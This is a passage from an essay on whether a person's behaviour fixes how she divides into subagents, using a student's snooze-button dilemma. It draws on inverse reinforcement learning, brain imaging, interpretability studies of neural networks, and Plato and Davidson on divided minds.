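*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for people like Ana, an important ambiguity remains even if we know the planner exactly.

They begin with someone who can join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of $30$. She divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$. Before she joins, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home.

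What she does depends on how she handles the conflict. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* one joins and then goes home, and a *sophisticated* one foresees that she would go home, so she never joins. In terms of temporal divisions, the resolute agent lets her first self decide everything, while the other two let each self decide when its turn comes.

Now suppose we know that Ana is sophisticated and that she multiplies everything in the future by 0.6. These two reward functions fit her equally well:

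| | Reward, first account | Reward, second account |
|---|---|---|
| Using the app that disables the snooze button | 0 | 3.6 |
| Getting up at six | 0 | 9 |
| Having studied, later in the day | 15 | 0 |
| Sleeping on | 10 | 10 |

In the first account, Ana has Laibson's weights, as before. She uses the app if she can (9 against 6) and otherwise keeps sleeping (10 against 9). The second account gives the same values. Getting up is worth 9 in itself, and using the app is worth $3.6 + 0.6 \times 9 = 9$ in the evening. Since all the values match, her choices would not distinguish the two accounts even if they were slightly random.

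On the first account, Ana wants to study and her impatience gets in the way. On the second, she gets nothing from studying but enjoys being up early and the disciplined feeling of using the app. If we treat her discounting as a mistake and remove it, getting up at six beats sleeping on by 15 to 10 on the first account but loses by 9 to 10 on the second. A friend who disabled the button without Ana's involvement would help her only on the first account.

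Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all problems that end after a limited number of steps. Whatever the person's true reward function is, another one produces the same behavior but has a different best policy for someone who discounts at a constant rate. The only exceptions are trivial environments and constant rates that match the person's discount over the first step. They leave open whether real people are closer to resolute, naive or sophisticated agents.

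So even a perfect theory of Ana's biases might not tell us what she would do without them. We would need another assumption, for instance that using an app has no value in itself.

### What several parts add

If a decomposition has only one part, its combination rule has no conflicts to resolve. It just turns that part's preferences into behavior, as a planner does, so a planner–reward pair is a decomposition with one part. The theorem also extends to decompositions with more parts, because for any list of parts, a rule that outputs Ana's policy regardless of the parts will fit her behavior.

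A modeler can also convert a division with two parts into a planner–reward pair. Suppose a study part and a rest part together produce Ana's policy under some rule $F$. Define a planner by

$$p(R) = F(R, R_{\text{rest}}),$$

which stores the rest part's preferences inside the planner. Applied to $R_{\text{study}}$, it yields Ana's policy, but now she is a single agent who wants to study and has a bias toward staying in bed. We could just as well store the study part in the planner. Ana would then be a single agent who wants to rest and has an odd compulsion to set alarms. The same pull on her behavior can thus count as a wish in one description and as a defect in another.

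Besides separating values from mistakes, a modeler who allows several parts has to decide how many there are and which of Ana's motives belong together in one part. The combination rule also has to do more than a planner, because it must settle conflicts between the parts as well as account for their errors.

To see the effect of the boundaries alone, suppose that three motives bear on Ana's choice at six. Her degree adds 5 to the value of getting up, while comfort adds 5 and health adds 3 to the value of sleeping on. One modeler groups health with comfort, so the study part favors getting up by 5 and the rest part favors bed by 8. Another modeler groups health with the degree, as something a sensible person cares about, so the sensible part favors getting up by only 2 and the lazy part favors bed by 5. Both modelers add up the pulls of two parts and predict that Ana stays in bed by a margin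 of 3. But they disagree about whether the losing part loses 5 or 2, which would matter to a helper who wanted to compensate that part.

### Why rational parts don't settle the division

Suppose Ana never makes a mistake. If she has only one part, this assumption removes most of the ambiguity. The planner must choose whatever the reward function favors, so she can't secretly hate everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching a rational agent in a single environment may still not reveal all her preferences, but an observer can learn the rest, up to a harmless choice of scale, by watching her in enough other environments.

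The same assumption narrows the possible explanations much less when a person has several parts. In the examples of Ana's Saturdays and her electives, no part made a mistake, yet incompatible ways of dividing her into parts predicted the same choices.

This problem arises even if Ana is perfectly consistent and acts on one utility function. If that function is the sum of her two parts' utilities, one part can want anything as long as the other offsets it, just as under logarithmic pooling. One part could care only about goats even though both parts and Ana as a whole are rational. If we assume she has only one part, we can infer what she wants from her choices, but then we have assumed the number of parts instead of inferring it.

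Even with a complete and correct list of Ana's mistakes, we therefore wouldn't know what her parts are. Rationality concerns how a part acts on its preferences, and doesn't determine how many parts there are or how her motives divide among them.

### What should a helper do about the snooze button?

There are at least three ways to interpret what Ana does at six. Each depends on a different normative assumption and implies different advice for a helper.

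| Reading | Normative assumption behind it | Advice to a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Snoozing is an error | Choices that Ana makes half asleep don't show what she wants | Disable the button |
| A part that wants rest has got its way | Any lasting pull on her behavior is the wish of some part | Look for terms that both parts can accept, such as two free mornings a week |
| Sleeping on is what she wants overall | What she does when the choice is in front of her shows what she wants | Leave the button alone, and perhaps ask why she keeps setting the alarm |

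The last reading can be consistent with Ana setting the alarm. She might set it because she likes to think of herself as an early riser, much as she enjoyed using the app on the second account above. We would then learn about her self-image from the evening choice and about her sleep from the morning choice.

If we assume that neither Ana nor any part of her makes mistakes, we can rule out the first reading. Only one of the other two includes a losing side for the helper to look after, and a helper who had solved the problem of separating values from mistakes would still not know which of the two to choose.

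### The rational agent inside

Economists face a practical version of the first reading. If people make systematic mistakes, a government that wants to satisfy their preferences can't infer those preferences directly from their choices. Economists usually treat deviations from rational choice as errors and reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this *preference purification* and argue that it relies on an unstated model of the human being, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its actions.

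If they are right, describing Ana as one agent who makes a mistake already divides her into an inner Ana who wants to study and a shell that wants nothing and gets in her way. This reverses the conversion from the previous pages, since a planner full of biases can become a second component. The only difference from dividing her into a study part and a rest part is that the modeler has decided in advance that the shell's pulls don't count as anyone's wishes.

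It is also unclear what Ana would do if she reasoned correctly. She knows what time it is, that the bed is warm, and what an hour of study is worth to her later, but she still has to decide how much an hour of comfort now matters. Purification works better when the mistake is about a fact, as when someone walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned whether the critics had shown that purified preferences lack a basis in psychology, or that economists have little evidence about them. He also questioned their view that policy should make it easier for people to choose, rather than try to satisfy their purified preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues accept that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked, but maintain that his response also depends on an inner rational agent.

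*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later paper, tries to defend purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality needs only to suppose that Ana's attitudes conflict and that some revised set of them wouldn't, without imagining a flawless reasoner inside her.

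This seems to me an improvement as psychology, since it doesn't assume there is a rational agent inside Ana. It helps less with deciding what she wants. Ana could make her attitudes coherent by giving up either her wish to sleep on or her plan to study at six, and a modeler still needs a normative assumption to choose between them.

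## Would knowing what happens in the brain settle the division?

So far, observers have divided Ana into parts using only her behavior. They would know much more if they could also look inside her brain. Similarly, if a temperature record doesn't show whether a room has one controller or two, we can open the device and look. Two boxes on separate cables would be a good reason to count two controllers. But if we found one circuit board with two switches, we would know exactly how the device works and could still disagree about how many controllers it has.

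### Behavior, algorithm and labels

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers only the agent's policy. *White-box* knowledge also covers the algorithm, the steps that lead the agent from a situation to an action. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that explain what the algorithm's modules do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A programmer who can run a program line by line, but with every name in it replaced by a random string, has white-box knowledge without the labels. People's knowledge of each other is patchier. When someone freezes on a stage, we label her as afraid without knowing what algorithm made her freeze.

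Many algorithms can produce the same policy. Two algorithms for Ana might differ only in that one works out the price of goats before every choice and then discards the answer. Others differ more deeply, as matrix mechanics and wave mechanics do, two formulations of quantum theory that turned out to be equivalent. Engineers who model a machine from its inputs and outputs usually pick whichever algorithm suits their purpose, or consider only one class of models. Another approach is to prefer the shortest algorithm. Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for inferring an algorithm from behavior, but not for inferring the algorithm's labels.

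To see why labels are a separate problem, suppose a scan shows that three modules determine what Ana does at six. Module A takes in the warmth of the bed and outputs 10. Module B takes in her exam timetable and outputs 9. Module C compares the two numbers and moves her hand to the snooze button if A's is larger. An observer who knows all this can still label the modules in at least three ways:

| Description | Module A | Module B | Module C |
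|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts | A part that wants sleep | A part that wants to study | The combination rule |
| One agent | Ana's estimate of how good sleeping on would be | Ana's estimate of how good studying would be | Her preference for the better option |
| One agent who makes a mistake | A disturbance that comes from being half asleep | What Ana wants | The planner that the disturbance misleads |

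The scan would still rule out some divisions. Ana's Saturday choices left open whether the part that loves guitar would rather sleep in or visit her parents. An observer with her algorithm could run the same morning twice, once with guitar and study as options and once with only sleeping in and visiting her parents, and see which pair of choices she makes. If her state that morning fully determines what she picks, this recovers the ranking behind each choice. The observer would still have to decide whether a ranking that lasts one morning counts as a part of Ana or as a mood.

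### How a "preferences" module can shrink to a wire

A modeler could restrict the labels by requiring them to match the connections between parts of the brain. In Armstrong's diagram, observations feed into a beliefs module and a preferences module, and both of these feed into an action selector. But these two modules have the same connections, so the modeler can swap their labels and the diagram still fits.

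The diagram also leaves the sizes of the modules open. A modeler can label almost the whole agent as the action selector and reduce "preferences" to a wire that passes observations along, with every arrow still in place. This labeling is simpler than a sensible one, which has to specify which neurons belong to which module, so a modeler who prefers simple labelings will tend to end up with it. It is another form of the indifferent planner from the Occam's razor theorem. The greedy and anti-greedy planners correspond to the opposite extreme, in which the preferences module includes nearly everything and the action selector does very little.

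A commenter objected that modular descriptions are often shorter. A program built from reusable pieces is shorter than one full of copied code, and specifying where the pieces begin and end adds very little length. Armstrong answered that the modules that best shorten a description probably won't be the ones that separate an agent's preferences from the rest of the agent.

The commenter's next example was a hockey game in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. If we know that each team wants the puck in the other team's net, we can describe what changes in one sentence. The commenter argued that an AI should find the idea of preferences useful for the same reason. Armstrong replied that people find this kind of description easy because they have a *theory of mind*, an ability to ascribe mental states to others. He said it may not be simple for an agent without one,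 but he thought the question worth investigating empirically.

The hockey example suggests that descriptions can be shorter when they include preferences, but it is less useful for deciding how many parts there are. We can treat a team as one agent or as six players who each want to score at the far end, and the switch is easy to describe either way.

Another commenter wondered whether preferences are something only onlookers compute from the agent's parameters, rather than part of the algorithm. A city's average rent, for example, is not contained in any of its buildings. If "Ana wants to study" is a summary of this kind, no scan, however good, will find a module that holds it, and two onlookers who summarize the same circuits differently may both be accurate. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might turn out to be a natural one once people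 had worked on defining them.

Armstrong's remedy is to enrich the concept of a preference until only clear preferences fit it. One assumption he adds is that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, so observations should affect the preferences module less. Others are that a sudden change in preferences usually comes with a personal crisis, and that a red face and shouting indicate anger. People have to supply these assumptions because observation reveals at most the brain's algorithm. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few of them are enough for a program to divide a brain into plausible modules. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many examples don't separate them.

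Some of these assumptions would prejudge the dispute about Ana. If she prefers sleep to study, that preference comes and goes within hours. A modeler who assumes that preferences change slowly has nearly ruled out the morning self before looking at the scan.

### Two systems or one value signal?

Neuroscientists have tried to find the parts directly. Laibson's discounting formula describes successive selves, but the same sum also describes two systems that work at the same time. With $\delta = 1$,

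$$u_t + \beta\,(u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + \dots) = \beta\,(u_t + u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + \dots) + (1-\beta)\,u_t.$$

On the right, a patient system counts every reward equally no matter when it comes, and an impatient system counts only what is happening now. With Ana's $\beta$ of 0.6, sleeping on gets $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ from the patient system and $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ from the impatient one, for a total of 10. Studying gets $0.6 \times 15 = 9$ from the patient system and nothing from the impatient one. These totals are the same as before, so we couldn't tell the two readings apart by watching what Ana chooses.

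In 2004, the neuroscientist Samuel McClure, Laibson and two others published a brain-imaging experiment designed to find the two systems. They expected limbic regions, which are involved in emotion and reward, to favor immediate rewards, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, to weigh rewards at any delay. Fourteen people chose between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount later while a scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The amounts ranged from \$5 to \$40 and the payment dates from the same day to six weeks later, with the two payments always at least two weeks apart. Each participant received the money from one randomly selected choice.

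Five regions, including the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, were more active when one of the options was money today than when the earliest payment was two weeks or a month away. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions responded to choices at every delay, and responded more to difficult ones. When money was available today, the lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the first five if people chose the later payment, and the two groups were about equally active if people took the money today. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the findings to thirsty people who chose between small amounts of juice or water over delays of minutes.

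But a single system could also produce the difference in the first group of regions, even if none of those regions is impatient or competes with others. If \$20 in two weeks is worth as much to someone as \$15 today, a region that only tracks how much she values each option will respond more strongly to \$20 today than to \$20 in two weeks.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, could separate the two explanations by having people choose between a fixed immediate payment and a later payment whose size and delay varied. Since the immediate payment never changed, a region that responded only to immediate rewards should have been about equally active during every choice. Instead, activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the later payment's value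 to each person, as inferred from that person's choices. These are three of the regions that were supposed to make up the impatient system.

Most later work fits a value signal more easily than an impatient system. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* reports that the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward than when they chose the smaller, sooner one. An impatient system should be more active for the sooner reward. Still, *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* (2015) presents the two-system and one-system views as both still viable, and a 2019 review, *Neurobiology and clinical features of impulse control failure in Parkinson’s disease*, lists both.

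Gell, Langner and colleagues (2024), in *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, pooled 72 experiments on delayed rewards from 46 studies and looked for places in the brain where the reported activity converged. Experiments on impulsive choice and experiments on subjective value converged on largely the same regions. The 27 experiments on choosing the later reward didn't converge anywhere, so the analysis didn't locate a patient part of the person. This doesn't show that no patient system exists. The method finds only activity that recurs in the same location, so it would miss a system that occupied different places in different tasks. The overlap between impulsive choice and subjective value is also ambiguous, because a defender of two systems could say that the experiments on subjective value had been detecting the impatient one.

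Gell and colleagues also pooled 123 experiments on holding back an action, such as not pressing a button when a stop signal appears, and found that these involved an entirely separate set of regions. A modeler who wanted to divide people by brain activity could therefore separate valuing things from stopping oneself. But neither part would be Ana's patient side or her impatient side. Her snooze might come from what she values at six or from a failure to stop her hand.

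The number of systems also depends on what a researcher includes. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a model by Frost and McNaughton with five systems, one each for perceiving the options, retrieving memories about gains, computing subjective value, comparing the options, and moving. None of the five needs its own preferences, so the model is compatible with a single Ana who has one set of preferences and five systems for acting on them.

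Even if the evidence for one value signal were overwhelming, Ana could still have several subagents. If her parts add up their pulls, something has to hold the total. A region that does so will have activity that matches the values inferred from her choices, but the parts could be upstream of it. Conversely, two separate regions needn't be two subagents. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports a magnetic brain stimulation experiment, which suggested that this region helps people wait by keeping their minds on their own future. We could call the region a patient part of the person, or a source of information about the future for a single agent.

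### What full access to a network reveals

Brain scans are blurry, and researchers can interfere with a living brain only in limited ways. But in an artificial neural network, they can read and change any connection and rerun the network as often as they like. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers use this access to look for a simple algorithm that explains what a network does.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for such an explanation single out one algorithm. They trained a tiny network on XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could do this by checking whether at least one input is on and then excluding the case where both are. Or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and answer yes if it finds either. Only the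 first method works out whether both inputs are on.

The network had two hidden layers with three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could search it exhaustively. They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of the network that do the whole task on their own, and found 85 that worked perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

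They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for parts that behaved like the steps of each. In this causal test, whenever changing a step changed the algorithm's answer, the matching change to the neurons had to change the network's answer in the same way. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

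Across a larger set of trained networks, fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect way of locating an algorithm, and none had only one circuit with only one reading. Preferring the circuit with the fewest pieces didn't single out an explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to dismiss a quite different account.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the causal test can become empty altogether. To apply it, a researcher needs a map that translates the network's internal states into the variables of the algorithm. They prove that if this map may be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

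- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to accommodate the steps of the algorithm.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every layer retains everything about the input, its state always contains enough information to calculate any variable of any algorithm, and an unrestricted map can do that calculation itself.

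In experiments that went beyond the theorem, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm to networks that couldn't do its task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the right one. To test for a match, they took the piece of the network's internal state that was supposed to record the order and replaced it with the same piece from another sentence. If the algorithm matches the network, the network's answer should change just as the algorithm's would. With a flexible map, it did so 100 percent of the time in language models whose connections were still random and which therefore had learned no English.

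With *linear* maps, which in these experiments could do little more than rotate the internal state, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. It improved roughly as the model got better at the task, as it should if the map reflected something the model had learned. But there is growing evidence that networks don't store everything in this simple form, so a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

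They also caution that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The map in the proof is extremely overfitted, and nothing guarantees that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The maps for the random language models did work on examples held back from training. In a smaller network, though, one of three candidate algorithms matched only about half the time even with flexible maps, probably because the maps weren't large enough.

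### What carries over to brains

These studies had one complete list of each network's connections, so there was no doubt about what the networks did physically. Researchers ran into ambiguity only when they looked for a simpler account of what the connections accomplish. Dividing Ana into subagents also gives a simpler account of this kind, so a perfect map of her neurons wouldn't by itself single out one division.

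Flexible maps probably cause the same problem with brains. Suppose researchers train a powerful program to find, in recordings of Ana's brain, a part that wants to play the accordion. If it succeeds, they should try the same program on people who have never wanted to play, because the match can come from the map, as it did with the random language models. A match would be more convincing if they had fixed a simple map in advance and it had worked only for accordionists.

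These numbers don't carry over to a brain. The XOR network had one trivial task, while a brain does a vast number at once, which might leave far fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one operation to four, presumably because the networks had less spare capacity, and then leveled off. But the count also rose steeply with size, with the median number of readings going from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It's unclear which effect would dominate in a brain, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not even extend to large language models.

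The theorem doesn't apply to brains as it stands, because it concerns networks that pass information forward through a fixed series of layers without randomness or loss. Brains are full of loops and noise, and they discard most of what reaches the senses. A flexible map can't recover the discarded information, so some algorithms that would match an idealized network should fail to match Ana's brain.

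### Wentworth's bet

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines an AI that calculates a person's preferences from a scan of their full connectome, the map of all the connections between their neurons. He asks whether it would find one general-purpose optimizer that approximately pursues a single utility function, or several that pursue different utility functions and negotiate with each other. He suspects that neither picture is complete, but would bet that the second is much closer to the truth.

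His committee theorem gives this bet only weak support, because the theorem is about choices and the bet is about what is physically in the brain. The interpretability studies also suggest that the AI's answer might depend on how it reads the scan. If there were no limits on how it mapped brain activity to committee members, it could probably find a committee of any size it looked for.

The bet would look good if the scan revealed several circuits that could each plan. An optimizer differs from a reflex in finding new means when the old ones stop working. Suppose Ana starts leaving her phone across the room, and one circuit in her brain responds by working out that a longer charging cable would let her keep it in bed. Meanwhile another circuit works out that she could lend the cable to her roommate. In a simulation of her brain, removing the first circuit should leave the second one planning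 as before. Changing what the first circuit aims at should change only the plans that serve that aim. For the two to be negotiating, what Ana finally does should also depend on what each circuit would accept or block, and the model should predict this in situations that nobody used to build it. Finally, an equally simple way of reading the scan shouldn't find a single optimizer that predicts just as well. (Whether tests like these can draw the boundaries between parts in general is a larger question.)

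Wentworth would be wrong if the scan showed a single planner that works for whichever goal is strongest at the moment. Sleep and study would then be two goals competing for the same planner. The five-system model has a single system for computing value, which looks more like one planner than several, so it may count slightly against his view. The evidence is weak, though, because people choosing between two sums of money in a scanner have almost nothing to plan.

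If the scan did find the circuit with the charging cable, it would be hard to keep calling Ana's snooze a mistake. Grogginess can make her hand slip, but it wouldn't explain why she bought a longer cable the day before.

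## Can conflict, reasons or the person's own endorsement draw the boundaries?

Neither Ana's choices nor a scan of her brain is likely to single out one division. But philosophers and psychologists have proposed drawing the boundaries between a person's parts based on conflict between desires, gaps between her reasons and what she does, how long each desire tends to prevail, or what she herself endorses. Such a principle could privilege one division if different people who applied it to Ana, without already having a list of her parts, all found the same boundaries.

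### Wanting and refusing at the same time

Plato gave the classic argument from conflict in Book IV of the *Republic*, where Socrates reasons roughly like this:

1. One thing can't do or undergo opposites at the same time, toward the same object and in the same part of itself.
2. A thirsty person who refuses to drink is drawn to the drink and holds back from it at the same time.
3. So what is drawn to the drink and what holds back are different parts of the soul.

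In the translation used in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Plato's Republic Part III*, Socrates concludes that when we find such opposites in the soul, "we aren't dealing with one thing but many." A spinning top seems to be a counterexample because it stands still and moves at once, but he replies that its axis stands still while its rim moves. He uses the thirsty person to distinguish reason from appetite, and a man who is furious with himself for wanting to stare at corpses to identify a third part, spirit.

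Ana looks like a good case if she mutters "I really should get up" while pressing snooze. But the argument requires both pulls to be present at once. If her wish to study is gone by six and returns at breakfast, the two pulls are never present together, so the principle doesn't divide her, even though a description with two successive selves fits her well. Before using the principle, we have to know whether she is in conflict at six or has changed her mind. Henden raises the same doubt in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* about people whose preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. It isn't clear whether they act against their own judgment or revise it.

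Commentators often complain that Plato's argument produces too few parts or too many. If every conflict makes a boundary, then Ana's appetite splits in two when she wants both toast and porridge but has time for only one. If each of her four wishes for Saturday sometimes conflicts with each of the others, no two of them can belong to the same part, so she has four parts.

Conflict also doesn't show which desires belong together. Suppose Ana wants to study, sleep in, play guitar and visit her parents on Saturdays. Studying conflicts with sleeping in, and playing guitar conflicts with visiting her parents, who can't stand the noise, but no other pair of these desires ever conflicts. Two parts are enough to separate the conflicting desires, but Plato's principle allows two ways of dividing the desires between them. Ana may have an ambitious part that wants to study and play guitar, and a homebody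 part that wants to sleep in and see her parents. Or she may have a dutiful part that wants to study and see her parents, and an easygoing part that wants to sleep in and play guitar.

Interpreters have tried to limit the number of parts by counting only some conflicts. On one reading, a part is a source of desires rather than a single desire. Reason wants what it judges to be good, while appetite wants a drink whether or not drinking is good. The choice between toast and porridge is then a conflict within appetite. According to a 2008 review of *The brute within*, Hendrik Lorenz argues that Plato's principle and the right examples of conflict show reason, spirit and appetite to be basic parts, with no parts of their own. But someone has to pick the right examples, and if we pick them because they set reason against appetite, we assume the parts they were supposed to reveal.

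Plato divides the soul differently in Book X, where the conflict is between beliefs. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who has measured it and knows it's straight. By that test, one part of Ana feels that the exam is far away and another knows it's on Thursday. These may or may not be the same two parts that want sleep and study.

Scholars also disagree about what Plato's soul-parts are. Price, in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, contrasts a strong reading, on which the parts are subjects with minds of their own, with a weak one, on which they are aspects of ourselves that tend to come into conflict. The parts are clearly subagents only on the strong reading. The weak reading helps with the toast example, though, since a conflict on one hungry morning isn't a tendency. Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, adds that Socrates takes the soul to be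 both many and one.

A stricter test requires something more than opposed desires. In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) says that a person exercising willpower seems to want most of all to give in and also most of all to resist, and explains this with a divided mind. Choosing between two breakfasts doesn't raise this puzzle, because Ana can simply want one more. The test would apply to mornings when she struggles and gets up, but it is little help with mornings when she rolls over without struggling.

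*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post from an AI safety research program, looks at what happens after one preference wins out over another. Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member, and his family serves chicken at Christmas. Whichever preference loses, he feels guilty and looks for another way to satisfy it, such as donating to an animal charity or being especially warm to his relatives. Because the losing preference still affects what he does, the post treats the two as competing subagents. Ana might likewise snooze her alarm at six and then study through lunch. But a single agent who wanted to get a certain amount of studying done by the end of the day would do the same, and could also feel bad about the lost hour.

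### Causes that aren't reasons

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that conflict alone doesn't divide a person. People often have good reasons on both sides of a question, weigh them, and decide. In his essay collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he looks instead at people who weigh their reasons and then act against the result.

He borrows an example from Freud. A man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home, he worries that it sticks out and might hurt someone. Suppose he judges that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, and goes back anyway. His wish to remove the danger is a reason to return, though in his own view a weaker one than his reasons for staying on the tram. But the wish also makes him ignore his principle that he should do what he judges best, and it isn't a reason against that principle. Davidson's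 argument, first published in 1982, then goes like this:

1. In cases of this kind, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.
2. We understand how this can happen between two minds. If someone grows a beautiful flower to lure you into their garden, their wish causes your visit, but you come for the flower and may know nothing about the wish.
3. So we can understand it within one mind if we divide that mind into partly independent structures, each more consistent than the whole.

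"The breakdown of reason relations defines the boundary of a subdivision," he writes. He doesn't say how many subdivisions there are or how long they last. They can overlap, and they don't have to be little agents, so they may not be subagents.

Ana satisfies the first premise if she judges at six that getting up is best, accepts that she should do what she judges best, and stays in bed because her wish for sleep makes her ignore this principle. To judge what is best all things considered, she must have weighed sleep and study together, so Davidson places both wishes within one division. The boundary therefore doesn't separate deliberation from impulse. There is no boundary on mornings when she thinks sleeping on is better, or when the chemistry of a half-awake brain moves her thumb. Davidson would call the effects of chemistry nonrational rather than irrational, because chemistry has no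 content that could be a reason.

Even the clear case can be divided in more than one way. Ana has a principle (do what you judge best), a judgment (getting up is best) and an intention (stay in bed). Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. To remove the inconsistency, we can separate the principle from the intention and put the judgment with either. If the judgment goes with the principle, one part of Ana believes that she should be up and is committed to acting on that belief. If it goes with the intention, one part judges that getting up is better but intends to stay in bed anyway, while the other is committed to doing what is best but has no view about this morning. Davidson separates the judgment from the intention, which is more natural, but consistency alone doesn't require it.

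The philosopher John Heil considers Davidson's account needlessly complicated. In a passage quoted in Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Heil suggests that a desire may just have more force than the person thinks it deserves. Ana ranks sleep low, but her desire for it moves her anyway. Amen answers that this explains how she can act against her judgment, but not how she can break her own principle. "Given my reasons, getting up is best" doesn't contradict "I'll stay in bed" until we add the principle, because the first is conditional on her reasons. With the principle added, an undivided Ana would believe an outright contradiction, and Davidson holds that we can't make sense of anyone who does.

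Amen's defense works only for someone who accepts Davidson's theory of interpretation, which says that we understand other people by assuming they are mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson admits that this assumption conflicts with dividing them. The boundary inside Ana would then be something her interpreters need to understand her, and another interpreter could restore consistency by assigning the judgment to a different part of her.

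Henden thinks the flower example doesn't support dividing the mind. The gardener's wish isn't your reason because it works indirectly, by getting you to notice the flower. Ana's wish for sleep also works indirectly, by getting her to ignore a principle, and this can happen in one undivided mind. He adds that "reason" can mean what justifies an action or what motivates it. The warmth of the bed doesn't justify staying there, since Ana has better reasons to get up, but it does motivate her, so she can act on it even though it's a bad reason.

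Henden also reports an objection from the philosophers David Pears and Sebastian Gardner that Davidson's parts only redescribe the problem. If weakness of will consists in an irrational cause, and an irrational cause also defines a part, then "a part of Ana made her snooze" just means that she was weak-willed. Henden thinks this partly misses Davidson's point, which may have been to describe a fragmented agent rather than to explain one. Still, he thinks we could stop talking about parts and say that Ana's motivation didn't match her evaluation, without losing anything.

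The criterion also gives boundaries where we don't want them. Davidson mentions remembering a name by humming a tune, where the humming causes the memory without being a reason for it. Self-improvement is a more serious case. If Ana trains herself to enjoy early mornings, her reasons come from outside her love of lying in, which gives her no reason to change. Davidson accepts that this too is a mental cause that isn't a reason for what it causes. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish reform from relapse. We could count only the irrational breakdowns, as Henden does when he discusses the argument, but then we need to know which of Ana's changes are irrational before we can find her parts.

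Pears made the parts much more like people. On his view, a part can plan and manipulate, so the part of Ana that wants sleep might keep the thought of the exam from having its usual effect. This is closer to a subagent, but Henden reports that Gardner and the philosopher Mark Johnston both object that it leads to a regress. If we explain a person's irrationality by how parts that reason like people interact, the same puzzles can arise within those parts, and we would have to divide them as well. Henden also finds the view circular. Pears draws the boundary where the cautionary thought fails to have its usual effect, then explains that failure by what the part on the other side of the boundary wanted, so the part would have to act before anything had separated it from the rest of the person.

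### How long does each desire prevail?

Ainslie sorts interests partly by how long each tends to prevail, which offers a boundary that doesn't depend on whether Ana is irrational. Motives that prevail for similar lengths of time conflict with similar motives. For example, a motive that prevails for only a few minutes has to be acted on at once, while one that prevails for weeks leaves time for planning. His scheme runs from pains and itches, which prevail for seconds or less, through addictions, which last for hours or days, to compulsions, which can last for years.

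Ana's sleep began to prevail at midnight on his hyperbolic curve, six hours before the alarm. But that figure depends on sleeping on being worth 10 to her. If we change only that number, and keep studying worth 15 at two in the afternoon, we get:

| Worth of sleeping on | Sleep prevails from | Time before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | about 5:30 in the morning | about half an hour |
| 9 | 4 in the morning | 2 hours |
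| 10 | midnight | 6 hours |
| 11 | 6 in the evening | 12 hours |

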